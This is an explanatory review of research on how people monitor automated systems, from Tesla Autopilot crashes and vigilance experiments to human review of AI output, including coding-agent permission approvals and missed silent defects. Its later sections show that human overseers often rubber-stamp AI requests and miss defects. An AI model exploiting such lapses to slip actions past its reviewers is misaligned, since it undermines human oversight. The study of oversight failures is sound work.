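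A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles an hour with its Autopilot system on when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the truck's trailer, killing its driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car driver for not paying attention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long.

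The 25 seconds are stronger evidence than the crash, because the car recorded them before anything went wrong. But the sensor measured turning force on the wheel, so it could have missed a hand resting lightly on it, and it did not record where he was looking. He could have been looking at something else, or half an hour with little to do could have dulled his attention, or he could have seen the truck and expected the car to brake, as some of the drivers on the test track did. The NTSB had firmer evidence about a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where it concluded that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. According to Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla's New "Full Self Driving" Technology* (2022), the board has raised driver inattention in several investigations of fatal Tesla crashes.

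One would expect to find inattention in nearly every such crash, because an attentive driver usually corrects the automation before it hits anything. To learn how dangerous inattention is, one also has to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong. If drivers are inattentive for a share $q$ of ordinary automated driving and in a share $s$ of crashes, inattention multiplies the risk of a crash by

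$$\frac{s/q}{(1-s)/(1-q)}$$

Suppose that 90% of crashes involve an inattentive driver. If drivers are inattentive a third of the time, as group C's activities might suggest, inattention makes a crash 18 times as likely. If they are inattentive 80% of the time, it makes a crash only 2.25 times as likely. Crash investigators can estimate the share of crashes that involve inattention ($s$), but calculating the added risk also requires the share of driving time that is inattentive ($q$), which only studies of ordinary driving can provide.

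Investigations of individual crashes don't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, and crash statistics haven't settled the question either. In 2017, the US road safety regulator suggested that Teslas with automatic steering were 40% less likely to crash. But Strayer and colleagues note that a later reanalysis found errors in the method, and that correcting them reversed the result. Tesla publishes its own crash figures, but they don't adjust for road type, and motorways are safer than most roads.

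### Messages to drowsy drivers

In September 2025, several outlets reported that Tesla was inviting drowsy drivers to switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise despite its name. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes two messages from the car's screen: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused" and "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Futurism quotes the same messages and says that owners had begun to notice them that month.

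Both outlets relied on reporting by the magazine WIRED, so they don't confirm each other. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes a Reddit post that credits the discovery to a hacker who had examined the code of a software update. People also posted the messages on social media, so the messages probably appeared in some cars, but it isn't clear how many drivers saw them or what those drivers did next.

Tesla's manual gives different advice. In 2023, Tesla introduced an optional drowsiness warning that uses a cabin camera to look for yawns and rapid blinks (Morris, 2023). In the version that Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* describes, the screen displays "Take a break", and the warning works only while the self-driving system is off. If the same is true in cars that show the newer messages, a driver who accepts the invitation to turn on self-driving also turns off the feature that detected her drowsiness,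 although the car may still check her attention in other ways.

A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car may leave the road within seconds, while automation may hold the lane until she wakes. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about videos of people asleep in automated cars, noting that nobody knows whether those drivers would also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and crashed.

A sleepy driver who uses automation to keep going may end up in more danger, even if it makes each hour of driving safer. Suppose it halves her risk of crashing in each hour. If she then drives for two more hours instead of stopping to rest after half an hour, her total risk doubles. In Neubauer's simulator work, having automation available did not relieve drivers' fatigue, and those who had the option responded later in an emergency. None of the road studies tested what happens when sleepy drivers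 accept an invitation to use automation.

### Which results the road evidence supports

Road and test-track studies bear on some of the simulator and laboratory findings much more than on others.

| Finding | Evidence from roads and test tracks |
|---|---|
| People check automation less as they get used to it | Mostly supports it, though some drivers are inattentive from the start |
| Harder work doesn't make people use automation more | Supports it, since drivers used automation less in demanding conditions |
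| People can look at a failure and still not respond | Supports it on a test track |
| Automation makes drivers less alert within minutes | Contradicts it for rested drivers new to the system, on short trips |
| Drivers respond late after supervising automation | Fits the crashes on the test track, but no public-road study tested it |
| Tired drivers are more likely to switch automation on | Barely tests it |
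| Hours of supervision cause passive fatigue | Doesn't test it |

The road findings favour trust and misplaced attention over fatigue as the cause of missed failures. Drivers' attention changed over weeks, as they got to know their cars, and there was little sign that automation tired them during any one trip. But the road studies were also much better suited to detecting misplaced attention than fatigue. A camera can record a phone in a driver's hand more easily than a loss of alertness in a driver whose eyes are open, and daylight commutes are unlikely to produce the fatigue that Desmond and Hancock expected after hours of doing nothing.

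The studies may also contradict each other on alertness because their driving conditions differed, rather than because the simulators were at fault. Scanlon's volunteers drove for an hour at night, and gusts of wind kept them busy when they were steering. Strayer's drove for 20 minutes in real traffic with a researcher beside them. To find out whether real danger or the length and monotony of the drive matters more, researchers could run a long, quiet drive on a test track at night, using drivers who already know the system. They would randomly assign drivers to supervise the automation or drive manually, and end with an obstacle in the lane. A third group would drive manually and switch the automation on only for the last few minutes. If this group avoided the obstacle more often than the drivers who had supervised for hours, the long supervision would be the cause. If both groups hit it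 equally often, the cause would more likely be what drivers expect an automated car to do.

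## What helps people stay effective as monitors

An additional task might help people who miss failures because they have too little to do. People who have stopped checking because the system always seems to work may need to see it fail, or to get a reminder when they look away. People worn down by long watches may need shorter ones. Researchers have tried versions of all these remedies, mostly in simulators, and some made people feel better without making them respond any faster.

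### Giving drivers another task

Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby reported an experiment in 2012 in which they sent people text messages during a simulated drive. Some typed their replies, some spoke them, and some could choose. Everyone then drove by hand and had to respond to an emergency. According to Matthews, replying to the messages made drivers respond faster if the car had been driving itself, but slower if they had been driving by hand.

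One would expect this if automation leaves drivers with too little to do. Messages distract someone who is already busy steering, but someone in an automated car may need them to stay alert. However, replying raised the drivers' distress and lowered their engagement, especially when they had to type.

Drivers in the experiment answered the messages while the car drove itself, and the emergency came after they had taken over, so the experiment also did not test how well they monitored the automation. A driver using partial automation has to notice that she needs to take over, and she could easily miss a failure while typing. Matthews himself says it is unclear whether answering texts is a practical remedy.

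Talking looks more promising because it leaves a driver's eyes free. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* reports an experiment with 180 drivers. One third answered trivia questions on subjects they picked, one third talked to a researcher on a hands-free phone, and the rest did neither. The talking took up two ten-minute periods of a 45-minute drive. It stopped 40 minutes into the drive, when everyone switched to manual driving, and two minutes later a van pulled out from the roadside.

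Drivers who had talked were less tired at the end, and those who had been steering kept a steadier position in their lane. But they braked no sooner for the van, and about as many failed to brake at all. Braking depended instead on how much of the driving the car had done.

| Before the last five minutes | Drivers who never braked |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 3 of 60 |
| Automated speed, manual steering | 10 of 60 |
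| Full automation | 13 of 60 |

In Saxby's earlier experiment, drivers may have braked late because they were still getting used to steering again. The middle row helps test this explanation because those drivers had been steering all along. They also braked later than those who had driven manually, but they had only just taken back the pedals, so the takeover could explain some of the delay.

Matthews's slides describe what is probably the same experiment, and add that the phone conversation and the trivia both reduced the loss of engagement. Drivers therefore felt less tired and more engaged, but were no better prepared for the van. Their reported tiredness didn't predict how fast they braked, and those who reported more confusion braked slightly faster. So drivers' own sense of their alertness may be a poor guide to whether a remedy has worked.

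An earlier simulator experiment described in the same article had nearly the opposite result. People in an automated car who played a quiz on a touchscreen started braking sooner for a crashed car in their lane than people who did a monotonous monitoring task, although both groups felt equally sleepy. The support for quizzes is weaker because the experiment compared them with a dull task rather than with no task. The dull task may have slowed people down more than the quiz sped them up.

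Starting a conversation only after the driver has taken over doesn't seem to help either. In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue*, Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer (2017) used full automation to induce passive fatigue, returned control to the drivers and then began a conversation that continued into an emergency. Drivers kept their lane moderately better while talking, but they braked just as late and worried more about things unrelated to driving. They were also less aware that they were driving badly. That lack of awareness could matter a great deal on a real road, because a driver who doesn't realise she is impaired has no reason to stop and rest.

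Matthews, Neubauer and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous intersections?*, reviewed the group's simulator studies and concluded that the effects of phone-based media depended on how the task was set up. Evidence from real roads suggests that the kind of task also matters. *Crash Risk and Mobile Device Use Based on Fatigue and Drowsiness Factors* reports that truck drivers had a higher risk of a safety-critical event when they used a phone for tasks that required looking at it, and a lower risk when they talked hands-free. These drivers were not using automation, and they may have saved their calls for easy stretches of road. They used their devices proportionately more in the early morning, when the body clock makes people sleepy, perhaps to stay awake.

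### The tasks drivers choose for themselves

Outside an experiment, drivers will find their own entertainment instead of answering trivia questions at set times. In *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) put 49 people in a simulator with a radio, magazines, sweets, hand-held games and a choice of films. Each person completed one manual and one automated drive, each about 45 minutes long, and could do whatever seemed appropriate.

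| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a film playing | 2.6% | 32.5% |
| Time with the radio on | 41.1% | 54.1% |
| Gaze on the centre of the road | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Time with eyes closed or nearly closed | 1.8% | 3.8% |

When traffic was three times as dense, drivers in the automated car looked at the road more and had their eyes closed less. Jamson and colleagues find this reassuring, and it does suggest that people don't stop supervising altogether. However, drivers can adjust only to dangers they expect. They can easily see dense traffic, but they get no warning when the system is about to lose track of a faded lane marking.

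Jamson and colleagues also suggest that the entertainment relieved some of the fatigue that automation causes. Their experiment can't show this, because every driver had the entertainment and drivers' eyes still closed more with automation. It also can't show whether the films made drivers miss failures, because the automation never failed. The drivers faced no real danger, and the researchers had invited them to amuse themselves, so people on a real motorway might watch fewer films.

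### Letting people see the automation fail

Someone who has never seen a system fail has little reason to keep checking it. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's life-support experiment, some participants received a few wrong diagnoses from the automated aid during training, while others only heard that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

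In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same kind of simulation to study a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm. All participants learned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, it also raised no alarm during two of the ten faults in training. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly before missing one.

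| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were tiny (the first percentages correspond to 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference is large. It had almost disappeared by the second silent fault, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. So people may learn equally well from a failure on the job, but training lets them learn without anyone getting hurt.

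The lesson was also specific to the kind of failure shown in training. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of participants followed it, whichever training they had received. Similarly, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't look for faults any more often while the aid was silent. Trainers would therefore have to demonstrate every important kind of failure, and they can't demonstrate failures that nobody has foreseen.

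Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its later mistakes. In a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with a similar aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it made a mistake. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The students who had seen the early failure had also checked slightly more of the necessary readings beforehand (97.4% against 92.0%), and this difference lasted the full two hours in the groups that worked that long.

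Laplace's rule of succession, which gave an operator's estimate after an unbroken run of successes, also suggests why one failure has such a lasting effect. If she has seen $k$ failures in $n$ checks, her estimate of the chance of another is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With the 2% threshold from the earlier example, someone who has seen one failure continues until her 99th check instead of her 49th, and someone who has seen two continues until her 149th. Each failure adds about 50 checks. An operator who handles hundreds of cases a week would get through 50 checks quickly, so an employer might have to stage failures regularly rather than once in training. None of these experiments tested this by following people for weeks.

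Seeing failures won't help everyone. Eleven students in Reichenbach's study followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had called up every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have barely taken in the readings. Seeing failures may also make people too distrustful. Students who saw an early failure trusted the aid less for most of the session, although it was right every time in between. If an aid is more accurate than its user, extra distrust could easily lead to more errors.

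Warnings alone did little, as one would expect from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Everyone in the missed-alarm experiment was told that the aid could fail, but most of those who received only this warning overlooked the first failure.

### Reminding drivers to watch

Many cars with partial driving automation try to detect inattention and respond with alerts that become more insistent if the driver ignores them. These alerts should help whatever the cause of the inattention, provided the driver has to watch the road to stop them.

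Attention reminders often don't keep drivers attentive. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed 14 people who were new to partial automation through a month with Tesla's Autopilot. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many of them learned when the attention reminder would come, and that some used this to continue distracting activities, making quick movements to stop the alerts. Drivers usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel.

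In the same study, as reported in CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the number that escalated to stronger alerts fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore fell by about 71%, since $0.36/1.26$ is roughly 0.29. Because drivers were triggering more reminders, they had more likely become better at answering them than much more attentive, which a manufacturer would miss by looking only at escalations.

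The alerts may still do some good. A driver who has to nudge the wheel every so often can't fall into a deep sleep unnoticed, and the study had no group without alerts for comparison. The system locked drivers out of Autopilot 16 times, but 12 of those lockouts involved the same person, so even the strongest penalty didn't reliably change that driver's behaviour.

A camera that tracks a driver's eyes makes it harder for her to look away from the road undetected, but she can still look without taking anything in, as did the drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view on the test track. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wants to test a prototype that would also take account of the driver's heart rate, how she is handling the car, and whether she glances at hazards, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). NHTSA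 plans to compare the prototype with a conventional monitor in a simulator, using 48 people who would each complete four ten-minute drives.

Four ten-minute simulator drives could show whether the new system helps drivers respond to a hazard, but they are too short for much fatigue to build up and give people little chance to learn how to get round the system. IIHS's drivers changed their behaviour over several weeks, so a system that works well in the simulator may work less well after a month of commuting.

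### Giving people some of the work back

Another approach is to return the task to the person from time to time. When the timing depends on the situation or on how the person is doing, researchers call this adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested it in 1996 over three 30-minute sessions of the cockpit tasks from the 1993 experiments. Halfway through, some people had to look after the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed.

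Everyone caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. People who then controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes went on to catch significantly more failures than those whose gauges stayed automated throughout. The method also worked when the system gave the gauges back only to people who had been monitoring badly. This is good evidence that returning control can improve detection, at least for the 40 minutes that remained. The reason is less clear, since handling the gauges may have brought back the habit of looking at them, taught people to recognise a fault sooner, or just given them a change of activity.

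Giving control back to a driver doesn't necessarily prepare them for an emergency. In Neubauer's experiment, the group that could use automation for five minutes at a time still responded late. The two results don't contradict each other, because those drivers chose when to use the automation, and the emergency tested how fast they steered rather than whether they noticed a failure.

Some cars share the steering with the driver continuously. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that people whose systems allow this are more inclined to take an active role in driving. They may have been more active drivers before they chose the car, and their inclination to take an active role doesn't necessarily mean they catch more failures.

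Automation that switches off when the driver intervenes can discourage people from acting. In the simulator that Jamson and colleagues used, the automation switched off if the driver turned the wheel by more than three degrees or touched the brake, so drivers had to disengage it to overtake and engage it again afterwards. They spent 32.3% of the manual drive in the fastest lane but only 13.3% of the automated one, and accepted a longer journey as a result. Drivers may also hesitate to correct a drifting car if a small correction switches the system off.

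### Breaks and shorter watches

Military drone operators often work eight-hour shifts in which very little happens. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) studied 22 US soldiers, none of them drone operators, in a four-hour simulated mission. The soldiers watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. For two hours there were 4 of these events a minute, and for another two hours there were 19, with a 15-minute break in between. About half the soldiers had the quiet part first.

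In the quiet part, they responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15, and roughly 80% from then on. In the busy part, they averaged about 91% with no significant decline, although accuracy did fall there when they repeated the mission on another day. Across both parts, responses slowed from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds by 45 minutes, and then levelled off. (The report gives a slower average for the busy part but describes the quiet part as slower, so one of the two is wrong.)

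On the second day, Kelley and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One group also had to keep a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand. Another got five minutes of bright blue-green light before the mission and again during the break. Neither countermeasure showed a reliable benefit, but the pandemic had cut the groups to five, five and ten people. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement, so it gives no good reason to adopt or abandon either one.

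The timing of the decline is more informative about how long watches should be. If a break restored people completely, so that each watch began again at 92% accuracy, two-hour watches would average 82.5% correct and half-hour watches 90%. Errors would fall from 17.5 to 10 in every 100 events. Cutting watches from two hours to one would help much less, raising the average only to 85%, because accuracy would already have reached its lowest level after half an hour.

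Kelley and colleagues couldn't tell whether a break restores people completely, because every soldier in their experiment had the same break and there was no group that carried on without one. They suggest switching people between tasks at set intervals, but didn't test that either. Half-hour watches would also need more staff and more handovers, and something could go unnoticed at each handover. A driver alone can't hand over to anyone, but can switch the automation off for a while or stop for a rest.

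### Which remedies improved detection

Only two of these remedies clearly made people better at catching an automated system's failures: letting them experience failures beforehand, and returning the task to them for a while. Both results come from laboratory simulations lasting a few hours at most.

| Remedy | Detecting failures or responding to emergencies | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures | Caught more failures of the kind they had seen | Trusted the aid less |
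| Ten minutes of manual control | Caught more failures | No evidence here |
| Answering texts during automation | Responded faster after taking over | More distressed and less engaged |
| Phone conversation or trivia during automation | No faster | Less tired and more engaged |
| Phone conversation after takeover | No faster | More worried |
| Attention alerts | Fewer escalated alerts, but no evidence of better detection | No evidence here |
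| Second task or bright light for drone monitors | Inconclusive | No evidence here |

Conversation and trivia made drivers feel better and steadied their steering, but improved nothing else. Texting made drivers feel worse but respond faster. A manufacturer that compared conversation and texting by asking drivers how alert they felt would choose conversation, which would not help its customers brake sooner in an emergency.

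## What this means for human oversight of automated systems

Companies and governments often try to make an automated system safer by having a person check it. For example, a radiologist confirms what software found in a scan, or a programmer approves code that an AI system wrote. As with drivers and drone operators, this works only if the person looks, recognises the fault and acts on it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why overseeing automated systems is hard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point: the more a system can do, the more its operator loses her skills and her awareness of what is going on, so she is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Loss of skill hardly came up in the driving experiments, because drivers don't forget how to steer in a few weeks. But a programmer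 who stops writing code may eventually become worse at recognising bad code, however carefully she looks at it.

Some people conclude from this that a human reviewer is a worthwhile safeguard if the job is well designed. Others think people should review much less, and only where they can add something. A third possible conclusion is that nobody should count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

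### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which here means relying on the output automatically or too much.

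These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Knowing about automation bias is probably a weak protection against it. Telling people that the aid could fail did little good in the life-support simulation. The Act also sets no detection rate that overseers must reach. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can. Gaube and colleagues propose the stricter standard of judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

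### Programmers checking a coding agent

The most detailed recent evidence on how people review an AI system's work comes from programmers using a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each. In each task, the agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. They could submit the code only after it passed those checks, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

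Each participant got correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed visibly, and a comment next to the failed checks explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. For example, one task was to add up members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this defect by reading the code or by testing a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it.

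Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence when they missed a defect was nearly as high as when they fixed it.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did something beyond the required checks.

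| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a test aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

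Most misses therefore came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. One participant said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own work. The five who had the evidence on their screens but didn't recognise it resemble the people in Manzey's experiments who called up every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

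Lost alertness and attention to another task don't explain these misses well, because the tasks were short and participants had nothing else to do. Many looked at the code and ran it but didn't know what to check. Skill seems to have helped, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. These results fit Bainbridge's concern, because if using agents erodes programming skill, it would also erode the ability to review code. The experiment didn't test whether that erosion happens, because it didn't follow anyone over time.

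The 39% is also an average over six defects that the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, while only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes. A different set of defects could easily have given a very different figure.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Participants also rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect, but catching it gave them good reason to feel thorough. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the catches from the misses.

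Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their solutions had done and fixed 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Some of this improvement may be due to practice. A visible failure also seemed to help briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

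The experiment didn't test the effects of fatigue or of reviewing for a whole shift, and four of every six outputs were faulty. Its results therefore can't show how a programmer treats the hundredth correct output in a row at the end of a working day.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors also make worse decisions when an AI system's advice is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped, but it didn't fully protect them from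 the effects of wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a mammogram study that found a larger effect. The 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which made the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped here too, but the share for very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

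Both results may exaggerate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice, which can make people more accurate than they would be alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes a comparison with no advice, and shows that bad advice can be worse than none. Clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure were right 62% of the time without AI, and significantly less often with an inaccurate AI system.

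A reviewer can also agree with a wrong suggestion without having been misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' diagnoses matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong. Only 12 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Across the whole trial, the AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

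*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, uses this stricter measure of automation bias, counting how often wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct assessment. The rate was 7%, which is much less alarming than the mammogram figures, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the measure alone.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users are clicking through by reflex.

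They may be, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose a share $b$ of requests is harmful, and a reviewer refuses a share $d$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Her approval rate is then

$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-d)$$

When most requests are harmless, as Anthropic says is likely, we should expect a high approval rate from any reviewer. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. An excellent reviewer who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests. A useless reviewer who approves every harmful request and refuses 3% of the harmless ones also approves about 97%.

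Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which suggests that they read the plans. But a user may reject a sensible plan because they had a different approach in mind, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that users catch errors.

Changes in approval habits are just as ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the same agent let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users might be growing complacent, or they might have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. The second explanation fits a finding reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes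 that increase as small.

Researchers can measure how many dangerous requests people catch only if they know which requests are dangerous. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on each tester's screen partway through the session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

This is much better evidence than the 97%, though it comes from a company explaining why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files are at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

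Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline seen in monitoring experiments, and it could come from boredom, tiredness or learning to expect that requests are harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the difference could also come from comparing different people. Testers who click quickly without reading get through more requests, so they may make up a larger share of those who reached 50. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command wouldn't fully solve this if some testers stopped before reaching it.

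### Which driving and drone findings carry over

Reviewing AI output differs from the tasks in most of the fatigue experiments.

| | Supervising a car | Checking a drone aid's advice | Reviewing finished AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system is wrong | Very rarely on real roads, about once a minute in some simulators | 13% to 40% of recommendations | Varies widely (2% of predictions in the lung trial) |
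| Time to respond | Seconds | Under a minute | Often as long as the reviewer wants, unless she has a deadline |
| Kind of attention | Continuous watching | Separate decisions in a steady stream | Separate decisions |
| Easiest response | Do nothing | Confirm or change, one click each | Accept |

People probably also check less after a run of successes outside driving, since the tendency doesn't depend on steering or speed. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described it in their own work. One said that once they knew the system was doing a good job, there seemed no need to keep examining it. People can also look straight at a problem, such as a stationary car or a wrong total, and not recognise it. How engaged or confident people feel is a poor guide to how well they perform. Drivers who had chatted on the phone felt more engaged but braked no sooner,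 and programmers were confident in code that was wrong.

The slow reactions of underloaded drivers are less likely to matter in code review. Drowsiness did little harm in Scanlon's simulator, where hazards stayed in view for a few seconds, and a page of code stays in view until the reviewer closes it. If her mind wanders, she can read the line again. A lapse does lasting damage only if she moves on without noticing it. That could happen often to someone working through a long queue. But nobody has established how quickly reviewers of AI output get worse, or whether they do so for the same reasons as people watching a radar screen.

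Someone who approves an agent's actions while it works makes separate decisions, but these decisions keep interrupting her own work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that she has to supervise the agent while using it for her own purposes. Her situation is closer to that of people in the 1993 cockpit experiments, who did several tasks at once, than to that of a pathologist studying one slide.

The drone operators' declining agreement with their aid may not transfer at all to programmers reviewing code, because disagreeing took the operators no extra effort. A programmer who rejects a piece of code has to explain what is wrong with it or rewrite it. A tired programmer should therefore accept more code if tired people avoid effort, or if fatigue makes people favour automation that takes work away. No experiment described here has tested this.

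Time pressure also differs, because a reviewer's deadline usually comes from her employer, who could change it, while a driver approaching a barrier can't get more time. People in the preliminary interviews said they checked less when they were in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make people abandon correct assessments for wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

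The error rate may be the most important difference. Two-thirds of the coding agent's outputs were faulty, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions to radiologists. People who see errors that often have good reason to look for them. In the lung trial, only about one prediction in 44 was wrong. If people look less hard for rare errors, as the monitoring experiments suggest, these studies are more likely to overstate than understate how often people catch errors in ordinary work. Higher stakes could have the opposite effect.

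### Making the reviewer's job better

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a person counts as a safeguard only if the organisation has chosen them deliberately, trained them, and given them enough time and the power to intervene. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. Fatigue threatens the last two most directly. But most of the programmers who missed silent defects lacked the necessary knowledge, so rest would have helped them little.

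Faas and colleagues also asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or settled borderline cases. The researchers recorded what participants liked rather than how many errors they caught, so the workshops support this design only indirectly.

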